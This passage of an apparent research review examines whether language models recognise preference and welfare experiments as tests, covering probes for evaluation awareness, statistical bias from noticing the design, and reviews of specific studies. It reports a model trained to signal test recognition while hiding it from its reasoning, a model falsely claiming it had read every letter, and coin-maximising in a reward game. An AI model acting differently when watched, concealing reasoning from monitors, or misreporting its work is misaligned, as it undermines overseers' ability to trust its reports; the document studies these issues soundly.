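| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

These results do not show the power law. The probe scores rise and fall among the Qwen models and drop steadily among the Gemma models. In most rows the probe does better than the model's own answers, which the study interprets as a sign that models represent more than they express. That may be true, but the two columns are not directly comparable, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the model's threshold for answering "test". A model that answered "test" every time would get about half of the prompts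 right, however well it could rank them. The probe column also shows the best result from many layers, while the models had one attempt. The smallest Llama model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

### What the probe may be reading instead

The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, and Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the wording of the probe's training prompts could explain the disagreement. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of implying deployment, wrapped them around identical tasks, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the deployment wording could move it from +0.94 to −0.82. The results of both earlier studies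 fall within this range.

A correlation based on four models is normally very unstable, but these were not random. When Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the scoring prompts, each wording gave much the same trend. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations. He estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine or ten wordings, but studies have typically used one.

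Noël's second objection is that the two halves of the 400 scoring prompts differ in format. The test half consists of multiple-choice questions, and the real half of user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "would" for tests and "write" and "me" for requests. A probe can therefore score well on this set by detecting format. To see how well a meaningless probe would do, Noël used the 2026 study's method but randomly flipped the labels for which answer meant "test". For four Qwen models, the resulting scores were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones.

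The 2025 trend held up better than the 2026 study's main claim, which was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation with size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from 0.60 to 0.56, though Noël couldn't run his stricter check on their models. For the 2026 claim, Noël found that redrawing the scoring prompts typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, so we can't tell from the data whether the best layer shifts with size.

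Devbunova's probe mistook rewritten user requests for tests, and it also classified none of her conversational test prompts as evaluation. Training the probe on data that separated layout from purpose largely corrected both errors, so the activations contain information about more than layout. Nayan and colleagues found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 after rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. These results make it more plausible that models represent the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that a model believes it is being tested or acts on that belief.

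If every question in a choice experiment has the same two labelled options and asks for one letter, a probe that responds to layout will give nearly the same reading for all of them. Those readings could make the whole experiment look test-like, but they couldn't show in which runs the model had noticed something.

Donnelly and colleagues tested a way to pick out the individual runs in which a model recognises an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised one, and to leave both the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. This labelled each prompt without relying on a remark from the model or a direct question to it. The sign seemed to be tied to evaluation, since its rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts they tried when the instructions stated that the interaction was not an evaluation. However, the model produced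 it on nearly all questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, even though the original model had sometimes remarked that such requests looked like tests of its intentions.

They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The best of ten linear probes reached a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. A method that translates activations into the words they make more likely reached 0.72, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. These figures are somewhat generous because each comes from the best version of its method. On one set, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean that a method detected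 awareness. On another, all three methods were close to chance.

Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and gave a sign of its recognition. A researcher who used a probe with an AUROC of 0.66 to filter choice data would discard many runs in which the model had noticed nothing and keep many in which it had noticed something.

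## How noticing the design biases choice data

Researchers can't yet reliably identify the individual answers in which a model responded to the design of an experiment. But if they assume how common such answers are and which way they lean, they can calculate how much the answers would distort the results. Each affected answer adds its own error even when every question is asked in a fresh context. If questions share a context, the answers can also depend on one another, which makes the usual remedies of repetition and counterbalancing less effective.

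### A mixture of two kinds of answer

Let *p* be the rate at which a model chooses option A when it responds only to the question, and *q* the rate when it responds to the design. If a share *r* of the answers are of the second kind, the observed rate is

$$(1-r)p + rq = p + r(q-p)$$

so the bias is $r(q-p)$. With *p* = 0.60, *q* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.30, the model appears to choose A 69% of the time instead of 60%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, where the utility gap is the log-odds of the choice, the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.80. A bias of nine percentage points has almost doubled the apparent strength of the preference.

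Noticing the design can also hide a preference. If the model chose A only 30% of the time when responding to the design, the observed rate would be 51% and the estimated utility gap would be close to zero.

When *q* equals *p*, noticing does not bias the data, however common it is. A model might realise that it is in a preference study and then name the task it would have named anyway. When noticing does change the choice, even a low rate can bias the data. If a model notices in only 5% of runs but then always picks a certain option, that option's rate rises from 10% to 14.5%.

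Comparisons between questions are sometimes safer than the rates themselves. Suppose the true rates of choosing A are 60% on one question and 40% on another. On both questions, the model guesses the hypothesis in 30% of runs (*r* = 0.30) and chooses A in 90% of those runs (*q* = 0.90). The observed rates are then 69% and 55%. A wrongly appears to be the favourite on the second question, but the difference between the questions keeps its sign, shrinking from 20 points to 14. If *q* differs between the questions, comparisons lose this advantage. For example, suppose the true rate is 50% in both conditions of an experiment, and the model guesses the hypothesis in 30% of runs. If it then chooses A 90% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, the researcher finds a difference of 24 points where none exists.

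Researchers who don't know *q* can still put limits on *p*, because *q* must lie between 0 and 1. If the observed rate is *o*, then

$$\frac{o-r}{1-r} \le p \le \frac{o}{1-r}$$

with *p* also limited to the range from 0 to 1. For an observed rate of 69% and an *r* of 0.30, the true rate lies between 56% and 99%. The model prefers A, but the data say little about how strongly. The direction of a preference is secure only while *r* stays below $2o - 1$, which is 0.38 here. A preference of 55% would be in doubt as soon as 10% of the answers might be responses to the design.

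### Agreement that comes from copying

Researchers often repeat a question to see how firm a preference is. If a model chooses A 60% of the time, two independent answers agree when both are A or both are B, which happens in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. Now put both questions in one conversation, and let the model copy its first answer half the time. The copied answers always agree and the others agree 52% of the time, so overall agreement is 76%. A researcher who assumed that the answers were independent would infer a much stronger preference:

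$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.76 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.76 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.86$$

When a model copies its earlier answer to a question repeated word for word, the average choice rate doesn't change, because if the first answer is A 60% of the time, the copy is too. A researcher with many conversations could see that 76% agreement between the two answers is higher than independent answers at that rate would produce. A single conversation wouldn't be enough to estimate the choice rate or the agreement rate.

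Survey researchers use a similar calculation to correct for careless or unstable answers. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published studies in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, with randomly assigned attributes. Each person answered five such questions and then the first one again, with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, people chose the same profile again 77% of the time.

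Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a definite preference and reports the opposite with probability $\tau$. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability $1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$, and any effect measured from the answers shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\tau$, so dividing by that factor recovers the true effect. At 75% agreement the factor is 0.71, and a measured effect of 10 points is corrected to 14. If half of the repeat answers were copied from the first answer, agreement would rise to 87.5% and the factor to 0.87, and the researcher would correct the same effect to only 11.5 points.

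The method requires the two answers to be independent given the respondent's preference. That is plausible for people in these surveys, since none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repeated question, even when asked to explain their choices in detail. But a language model that is asked both questions in the same context still has the first question and its own answer available word for word.

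Models tend to keep an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that received advice after a first answer changed that answer 17.2% of the time when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. But seeing earlier answers can also make a model vary its choices. In *B-score* (2025), Vo, Taesiri and colleagues asked eight models each question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in one conversation, shuffling the options each time. On questions about preferences, GPT-4o's most common answer in fresh contexts made up 89% of its replies there and 68% in the conversation. On questions that asked for a random choice, the share fell from 77% to 29%. Across all eight models, the average drop was 27 percentage points on preference questions and 41 on random-choice questions.

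Vo and colleagues interpret the drop as models correcting a bias once they can see their earlier answers. This is convincing for the random questions, where an even spread is the correct result. For preferences, the model may instead have taken 30 identical questions as a request for variety. If so, the conversation distorted its answers, and the undistorted ones are those it gave in fresh contexts.

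Copying and deliberate variation can also cancel out in the agreement rate. In the example with a 60% preference, suppose that the model copies a quarter of its repeated answers and reverses another quarter. Agreement is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 51%, almost the same as the 52% expected from independent answers, although half of the repeats were not independent. Agreement clearly below 50% would be easier to interpret, because independent draws from a fixed preference between two options can't produce it.

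### When counterbalancing fails

Counterbalancing works well when people or models answer each version separately. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose the first of two proposals 55.8% of the time. Because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, this preference for the first proposal didn't bias the estimated effects of the features.

Suppose a model has no preference between A and B but chooses whichever is listed first 70% of the time. The researcher asks with A first, then again with B first. The table compares fresh contexts with a shared context in which the model always repeats either the option or the position it chose in the first answer.

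| Design | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average | Same option both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | 70% | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Shared context, copies the option | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Shared context, copies the position | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0% |

If the model copies the option, the second presentation repeats the position bias of the first instead of cancelling it. The researcher infers a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of A, though the true gap is zero. The usual check for position bias, whether the answer changes when the options swap places, would find no bias. If the model copies the position, the average is correct, but the model appears to contradict itself every time.

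Randomising which order comes first removes the order bias from the average. The model chooses A 70% of the time in both orders if the conversation starts with A listed first, and 30% of the time in both if it starts with B first. Each start occurs in half of the conversations, so A's average across many conversations is 50%.

Within any one conversation, though, the first answer about a pair still determines the later ones. In the experiment with 20 tasks, each task appears in 19 pairs, and each pair has ten versions. If the model copies its first choice in every pair, a task's 190 results amount to 19 independent outcomes. For a task with no advantage over the others, the standard error of its win rate is then about 11 percentage points instead of 4. Some tasks will look popular by chance, and their results will look robust to order and wording.

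Randomising also fails if the model is more attached to some answers than to others. Let the same model stick with A whenever it has chosen A, but decide afresh whenever it has chosen B. This could happen if A is helping a stranger and B is gaining resources, and a reversal on A would look bad. When A comes first, the model chooses A 70% of the time and keeps it. In the other 30% of cases it decides again with A now second, and picks A 30% of the time. On the second presentation it therefore chooses A at a rate of

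$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.79$$

If B comes first, the second rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, which is also 0.79. The first answers average 50% for A and the second answers 79%, so pooling them gives 64.5%, despite perfect randomisation and no initial preference.

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) analyses this problem for human experiments. Counterbalancing removes carry-over, the influence of an earlier condition on a later one, only if that influence is the same in both directions. Researchers usually can't verify this beforehand. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the two periods, and only the first period's estimate is free of carry-over. In the example, using only the first answers would have given the correct 50%.

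Medicine has long faced the same difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) explains that giving each patient two treatments in turn suits conditions such as migraine or asthma, but not when the treatment is an operation that cures the patient. Ho and Min suggest leaving a gap between conditions so that the effect of the first can wear off. Researchers who study people can't be sure the gap is long enough. For a language model, starting a fresh context removes the carry-over completely, provided nothing else passes from one call to the next.

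### How much evidence repeated answers carry

Copying also reduces the amount of information in the data. The standard measure of the loss is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. If the answers come in groups of *m*, and any two answers in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

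$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the effective sample size. For two answers, copying half the time produces a correlation of 0.5. If ten repeats of each pair are all correlated to that degree, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,900 answers on 190 pairs of tasks then carry as much information as about 345 independent ones, and a correct confidence interval is 2.3 times as wide as a naive one.

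More repeats hardly help, because the effective number of answers per pair approaches $1/\rho$ as *m* grows, and $1/\rho$ is 2 here. Ten repeats give 1.8 effective answers per pair, and a hundred give 1.98. Even with unlimited repeats, the 190 pairs would be equivalent to at most 380 independent answers.

A weak correlation across the whole conversation can reduce the number of independent answers more than a strong one within each pair. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found that a model's earlier answer shifts its answer to a different question about the same subject, sometimes in the opposite direction. In the task experiment, each task comes up 190 times, so answers about one pair could easily affect answers about others. If every two of the 1,900 answers had a correlation of just 0.01, the factor would be about 20, leaving the equivalent of 95 independent answers. *What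 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a stricter rule to tests in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last. It counts a hundred such attempts as a single trial and requires a new start with no shared state for the next, so by that standard one conversation of 1,900 questions is also a single trial.

Answers to the same question can be correlated even when none is copied from another. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, sampling ten judgments per item. On a balanced set of items, the correlation between judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In their statistical model, the correlation arises because each item has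 its own acceptance rate, which all ten judgments share. At the median correlation across all their settings, a standard error calculated as if the ten judgments were independent would be about 2.7 times too small.

This second kind of correlation matters for some claims and not others. A researcher measuring how often a model chooses poem editing over a particular spreadsheet task can count each fresh repeat as a full observation. But a claim that the model prefers creative work to clerical work generalises beyond the pairs tested, so asking about the same pair again adds little evidence for it. Copying damages both kinds of claim because it makes repeats uninformative even about the pair being tested.

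*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for counting repeated answers as independent, and recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead adjusts the standard error for the correlation within groups of questions. If the answers in a group agree perfectly, each group counts as one observation. Both methods correct the claimed precision if the groups contain all the answers that influence one another. Neither corrects a biased choice rate, so in the example where A always comes first, they would only widen the interval around the wrong 70%.

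### Consistency tests and memory

Researchers can also examine preferences by checking whether answers to different questions are consistent. For paired choices, this usually means looking for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Twenty tasks form 1,140 groups of three. A model that answers every pair at random in fresh contexts would, on average, produce cycles in a quarter of them, or 285.

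When all the questions share a context, a model with no preferences could avoid cycles by choosing whatever follows from its earlier answers and choosing at random when nothing does. After saying that it prefers A to B and B to C, for example, it would choose A over C. Its final ranking would be perfectly consistent, but it might produce a different, equally consistent ranking in the next conversation. The violations that Chawla and colleagues found came from prompts with a single pair, where the models had no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

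Economists use a more demanding test on choices made under a budget. A person or model receives, say, 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes, and the prices change from round to round. Choosing one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the chosen one. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a series of choices reveals one bundle to be at least as good as a second, the second is never chosen when the first would have cost less. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of such choices satisfies GARP if and only if it could have come from maximising a single well-behaved utility function.

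Two rounds are enough to violate it.

- **Round 1.** Meat costs 2 points per unit and tomatoes half a point. The model buys 35 units of meat and 60 of tomatoes. It could have had 20 of meat and 80 of tomatoes for 80 points.
- **Round 2.** Both cost 1 point per unit. The model buys 20 of meat and 80 of tomatoes. It could have had 35 of meat and 60 of tomatoes for 95 points.

Each choice reveals a strict preference for its bundle over the other, so the two choices contradict each other. Researchers measure how serious such violations are with the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest share of each budget that can be counted as available without producing a contradiction. Perfect consistency scores 1. These two rounds score 0.95 because the round 1 bundle no longer costs less than the round 2 budget once that budget is reduced to 95%.

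The same two choices can come from two conversations that are each perfectly consistent. In round 1 the model spent 70 points on meat and 30 on tomatoes. If it had done so in every round of that conversation, whatever the prices, it would have scored 1, because a fixed split maximises the utility function

$$U = 0.7 \ln(\text{meat}) + 0.3 \ln(\text{tomatoes})$$

In the other conversation, the model might have started with 20 points on meat and 80 on tomatoes, repeated that split, and also scored 1. It could have picked each conversation's first split arbitrarily and repeated it because it could see its earlier answers. In that case, a perfect score within a conversation shows that the model stuck to its earlier choice, but not that it had a preference before the conversation began. Only a test that combined the two conversations would reveal the conflict.

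*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind on a GPT model, gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budget decisions about risk, delayed rewards, sharing with another person, and food. The model's average index exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the average for the 347 people who made the same decisions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that tests with only two goods and few budgets could be more demanding.

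Chen and colleagues also found that the preferences they estimated varied less across simulated participants than across people. This is evidence against GPT-3.5 adopting an arbitrary rule each time, since arbitrary rules should differ. But their main tests used a temperature of 0, which left little randomness to produce different rules. A model can also pass the test by splitting the points equally every time, which requires neither memory nor anything like a taste for the goods.

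Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave similar tasks to four models in a running dialogue that included all earlier rounds. Average scores ranged from 0.953 to 1.000 across models and types of decision. When they put all 25 tasks into one prompt, the scores of the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fell significantly, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected. The format therefore matters for some models, but this comparison can't measure how much memory contributes, because a model has access to its earlier answers in both formats.

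A high consistency score also needs to be compared with chance, because with some sets of budgets even random choices are rarely inconsistent. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models five moral questions in 161 rounds, with a different set of permitted answers in each round after the first. He compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated participants who chose at random from the same sets. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated participants, when about two would be expected to by chance. Several others chose "Option 1" in every constrained round, which was equivalent to choosing at random because the options were in random order.

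Seror cautions that even the models that passed may not have been guided by moral principles, since the test shows only that they answered as if they were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the theory behind these tests assumes a single agent makes all the choices, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. A shared context can make the choices look like a single agent's because the model can stay consistent with its earlier answers. In fresh contexts, any consistency has to come from the model itself and from what the prompts share.

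## What published studies of preferences and welfare can still show

Studies that attribute preferences to language models usually rely on the same two premises. The first is that a model keeps making the same choices when researchers reword the question or swap the options. The second is that the test itself doesn't produce this stability.

Noticing the experiment mainly casts doubt on the second premise, because a model that recognises a preference test could feign the same preferences in every call. Critics can also dispute the first premise, or accept both and still reject the conclusion. A model might answer questions about its preferences very consistently without those answers influencing anything else it does.

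### What a model can see in each study

Mazeika and colleagues make the boldest claim, that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they scale up. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the choices behind such claims stay the same when the question comes up during a writing task. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, varied the answers models could give. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to measure welfare, first by letting models choose between rooms of letters and then with a questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), a research post on work with Yujun Zhou, examines whether models write better when an outcome they say they prefer is at stake.

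| Experiment | What the prompt contains | Permitted answers | Visible purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | One pair of outcomes | A or B | Asks which the model would prefer |
| Mahajan and colleagues | One pair of values, or one dilemma | Two options, with "equal" and "depends" sometimes added | Asks for a priority or a moral decision |
| Trhlik and colleagues | One pair, usually within a writing task | Reasoning, then A or B | Partly hidden by the task |
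| Tagliabue and Dung, rooms | The setting and up to 100 earlier actions | Any room or letter, or waiting | Not stated |
| Tagliabue and Dung, questionnaire | One statement | A rating from 1 to 7 | Asks the model about itself |
| *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, writing | One task and what a win would fund | A piece of writing | Presented as a competition |

Only the rooms experiment shows a model its own earlier choices, so it is the only one in which a model could notice a repeat.

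### How stable the choices are

The case for the first premise is strong. Mazeika and colleagues usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, with the options in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three options they sampled formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with a quarter for random answers. They also repeated the measurements on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, reworded questions or different option labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

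Swapping the order of the options changed some answers. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders. It always took $10,000 over the car, and always took the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. As evidence, they show that the utilities predict other choices better when answers are averaged over both orders.

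An ordinary position bias would produce the same results, since it would decide the answer only when two options are close in value, and averaging would cancel it whatever its cause. The evidence therefore supports averaging but doesn't show that the model was trying to communicate indifference.

Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority. To measure what they call revealed preferences, they used 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which each action served certain values. In the expanded version of each test, a model could answer "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing.

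Many models often chose these neutral options. On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. On the dilemmas, small Mistral models answered neutrally almost every time, while Llama models mostly still chose a side. Forcing a choice had apparently produced a ranking of priorities where many models would otherwise have declined to give one.

The answer format also affected how well stated priorities matched the choices in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-3.1-405B, it was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, which the researchers then left out of the ranking. Part of this rise may come from new question wording, because the first condition reproduced an earlier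 protocol and the second used its own templates. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, since few clear choices remained to rank.

Neutral answers may be no more honest than forced ones. "It depends" is a safe reply to a moral question, so a model that suspected a test might choose it to avoid criticism. Mahajan and colleagues didn't vary how test-like the dilemmas looked, so their results can't distinguish this caution from a real lack of preference.

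### Changing the reason for the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness by changing how the question looked or adding unrelated text before it. Trhlik and colleagues instead changed the model's reason for answering. They placed the same kinds of choice in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with those from the bare question. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned briefly and then had to pick A or B, making more than 1.2 million choices in total.

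In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly between contexts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150. At the 5% threshold used, about one comparison in 20 should look significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect and rewording had little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons.

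The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. At first sight the rankings hardly changed, since the average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96. But a correlation over so many outcomes can hide considerable movement. If $d_i$ is the number of places that outcome *i* moves, the correlation for *n* outcomes is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When two rankings of 50 outcomes have a correlation of 0.96, an outcome typically moves about four places between them. Saving a life can stay far above winning a small sum while the outcomes within each category change order. Trhlik and colleagues found that 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. A strong correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes is compatible with many changes in order among closely ranked ones, which also weakens the robustness checks on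 GPT-4o.

Some of the local changes affect the results that attract the most attention. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video blog context and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, also varied across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing only the two extremes exaggerates the typical difference, and the average ratio between two contexts was 1.55. Sampling noise would push both ratios above 1 even if context had no effect.

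Recognising the bare question as an experiment can account for only a small part of the shifts in results between it and the four writing tasks. If it were the main cause, the writing tasks should broadly agree with one another. The figures that Trhlik and colleagues report imply that an outcome moved by an average of 2.4 places between two writing tasks, almost as much as the 2.7 places between the bare question and a writing task. Noticing a test may still affect the overall level of the answers, since all five versions end in the same choice between A and B and a capable model could recognise a test in any of them.

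A simpler explanation is that the model chose what would suit the text. Someone helping with a Reddit post might write that one country has better vibes without holding that opinion. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Either way, a ranking from bare questions may not predict the choices a model makes while working.

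Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on the model's task preferences and on how it trades welfare measures against the values it learned in training. Trhlik and colleagues cite the card as early support for their own finding, because pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who was asking and how. They add that the card covers a single model family and a narrow welfare scenario. One would expect a model that adjusts its answers to please people to answer differently depending on who asks, but a model could also have good reasons to answer a researcher and a customer differently.

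### Whether the test creates the stability

Some stability comes from the procedure. Mahajan and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token at each step, and they argue that the rankings are therefore "highly stable across identical runs". Any model would be, since even one with only a 51% chance of choosing A under ordinary sampling would choose A every time. Only their comparisons across wordings and orders can show stability that the procedure doesn't guarantee.

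Mazeika and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling at a temperature of 1. The most convincing evidence for the second premise, however, is that some results are unflattering, and a model that recognised the test and wanted to look good would be unlikely to produce them on purpose. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny valuing one country's population over another when asked outright.

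A model might produce lopsided exchange rates between lives by accident, because researchers calculate the rates from many choices and no single prompt shows them. If the model favoured the poorer country in each call because that seemed generous, the combined choices could give a lopsided rate. But this wouldn't explain a preference for Japanese over American lives, or for the model's own wellbeing over a person's.

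Other results in the same study are easier to explain as models saying what is expected of them. Larger models gave low utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. A model that actually rejected coercion would answer this way, but so would one that recognised a question about dangerous AI and gave the expected answer. Both models' answers would be stable across changes in wording, order and language, so the robustness checks cannot distinguish them.

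Models don't always behave as a prompt tells them to, which limits how far obedience can explain such data. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values in its instructions and told it to follow that ranking strictly in every conflict. The models' choices in the dilemmas often matched their rankings less closely as a result, including for all the Claude models. If an explicit instruction had so little effect, a vague hint about a study's purpose may have little effect too. However, a hint such as "choose the kind answer" would be much easier to follow than a ranking of 16 values applied to a complicated dilemma.

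### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung wanted to know whether models act on the interests they report. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about. They sent each model three open-ended prompts, 100 times each. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7's answers were more mixed, with AI and creativity among the most common themes.

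Each model then explored a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The program shuffled the rooms and letters for every session. Each session began with a tour in which the model read the first 25 words of every letter. After the tour, it could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. It replied to each letter it read, and the program regularly invited it to write in a diary.

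Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, the model explored freely. The other two introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In one, the model had 200 coins to spend, and entering its favourite room cost 20 while entering the criticism room cost 2. In the other, the model earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, where equal attention to all four rooms would give 25%.

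| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% is notable when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. But the models could use coins only to buy entry, and they had plenty. Every Opus 4 session with a recorded balance in the cost condition ended with at least 128 of the 200 coins left. The researchers point out that they gave the models no reason to save or spend. The evidence from the rewards is also weaker than it looks from the averages. On average, Opus 4 read slightly more letters in its favourite room than in the criticism room, but it read more there in only four of the ten sessions and fewer in five.

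Because the model could see its recent actions, its later choices may have followed its earlier ones. Its first choice of room after the tour doesn't have this problem. That choice also came before any mention of coins, so the three conditions can be combined. Opus 4 began in its favourite room in 23 of 30 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16. Choosing at random would give seven or eight. Even Sonnet 3.7, which spread its reading almost evenly, seems to have preferred that room at first.

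Why the models went there is less certain. No room contained another model's favourite topics, so the experiment can't show that the models were looking for the subjects they had named. They may just have preferred friendly, open-ended letters to coding, repetition and insults.

### What the models made of the building

In pilot sessions used to calibrate the criticism, Opus 4 often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It stopped making these remarks in the main sessions. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that the tone of the letters explains the change, because letters that directly challenged the model's values or boundaries seemed more likely to make it suspicious.

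Opus 4 kept a diary, so the absence of remarks about being evaluated is more informative than it would be in a study that allowed only one-letter answers. The model did comment on the structure and fairness of the setting, so it noticed the structure but never said it was being evaluated.

In over 95% of test runs, Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after five to seven minutes, claiming that it had visited every room and answered every letter. Tagliabue and Dung tried two fixes. When they told it how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, it finished each room before moving on. When they told it that the building contained 80 letters, it explored more but treated the number as an instruction to read all 80. They dropped both fixes and shortened its sessions instead.

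Sonnet 3.7 was evidently looking for a task, and it took a plain fact about the building as a description of one. Something similar may explain why it had no favourite. In four of its ten free sessions it read exactly two letters in every room, which looks more like systematic coverage than indifference. A model can misread the purpose of an experiment in this way without suspecting that it is being tested.

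The rewards may have had the same effect, since a game that gives out coins is obviously about collecting them. Sonnet 3.7 ended its reward sessions with an average of 1,150 coins, mostly from going in and out of the criticism room, and wrote that it could "effectively optimize for specific goals". Tagliabue and Dung answer that not all the models maximised coins. Opus 4 sometimes described its coin collecting as hypocritical, and in one session it stopped entering rooms so as to resist the temptation. These differences suggest that the models did not all react in the same way, but one model may have taken the coins as the goal and another as a test of character.

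The first choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are the experiment's best evidence that models' behaviour matches their stated interests. A guess about what the task required is unlikely to explain these choices, because nothing in the instructions pointed to the favourite room. Tagliabue and Dung also note that the letters appeared to come from different users with different interests, so the models had no obvious audience to please.

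### A welfare questionnaire in separate calls

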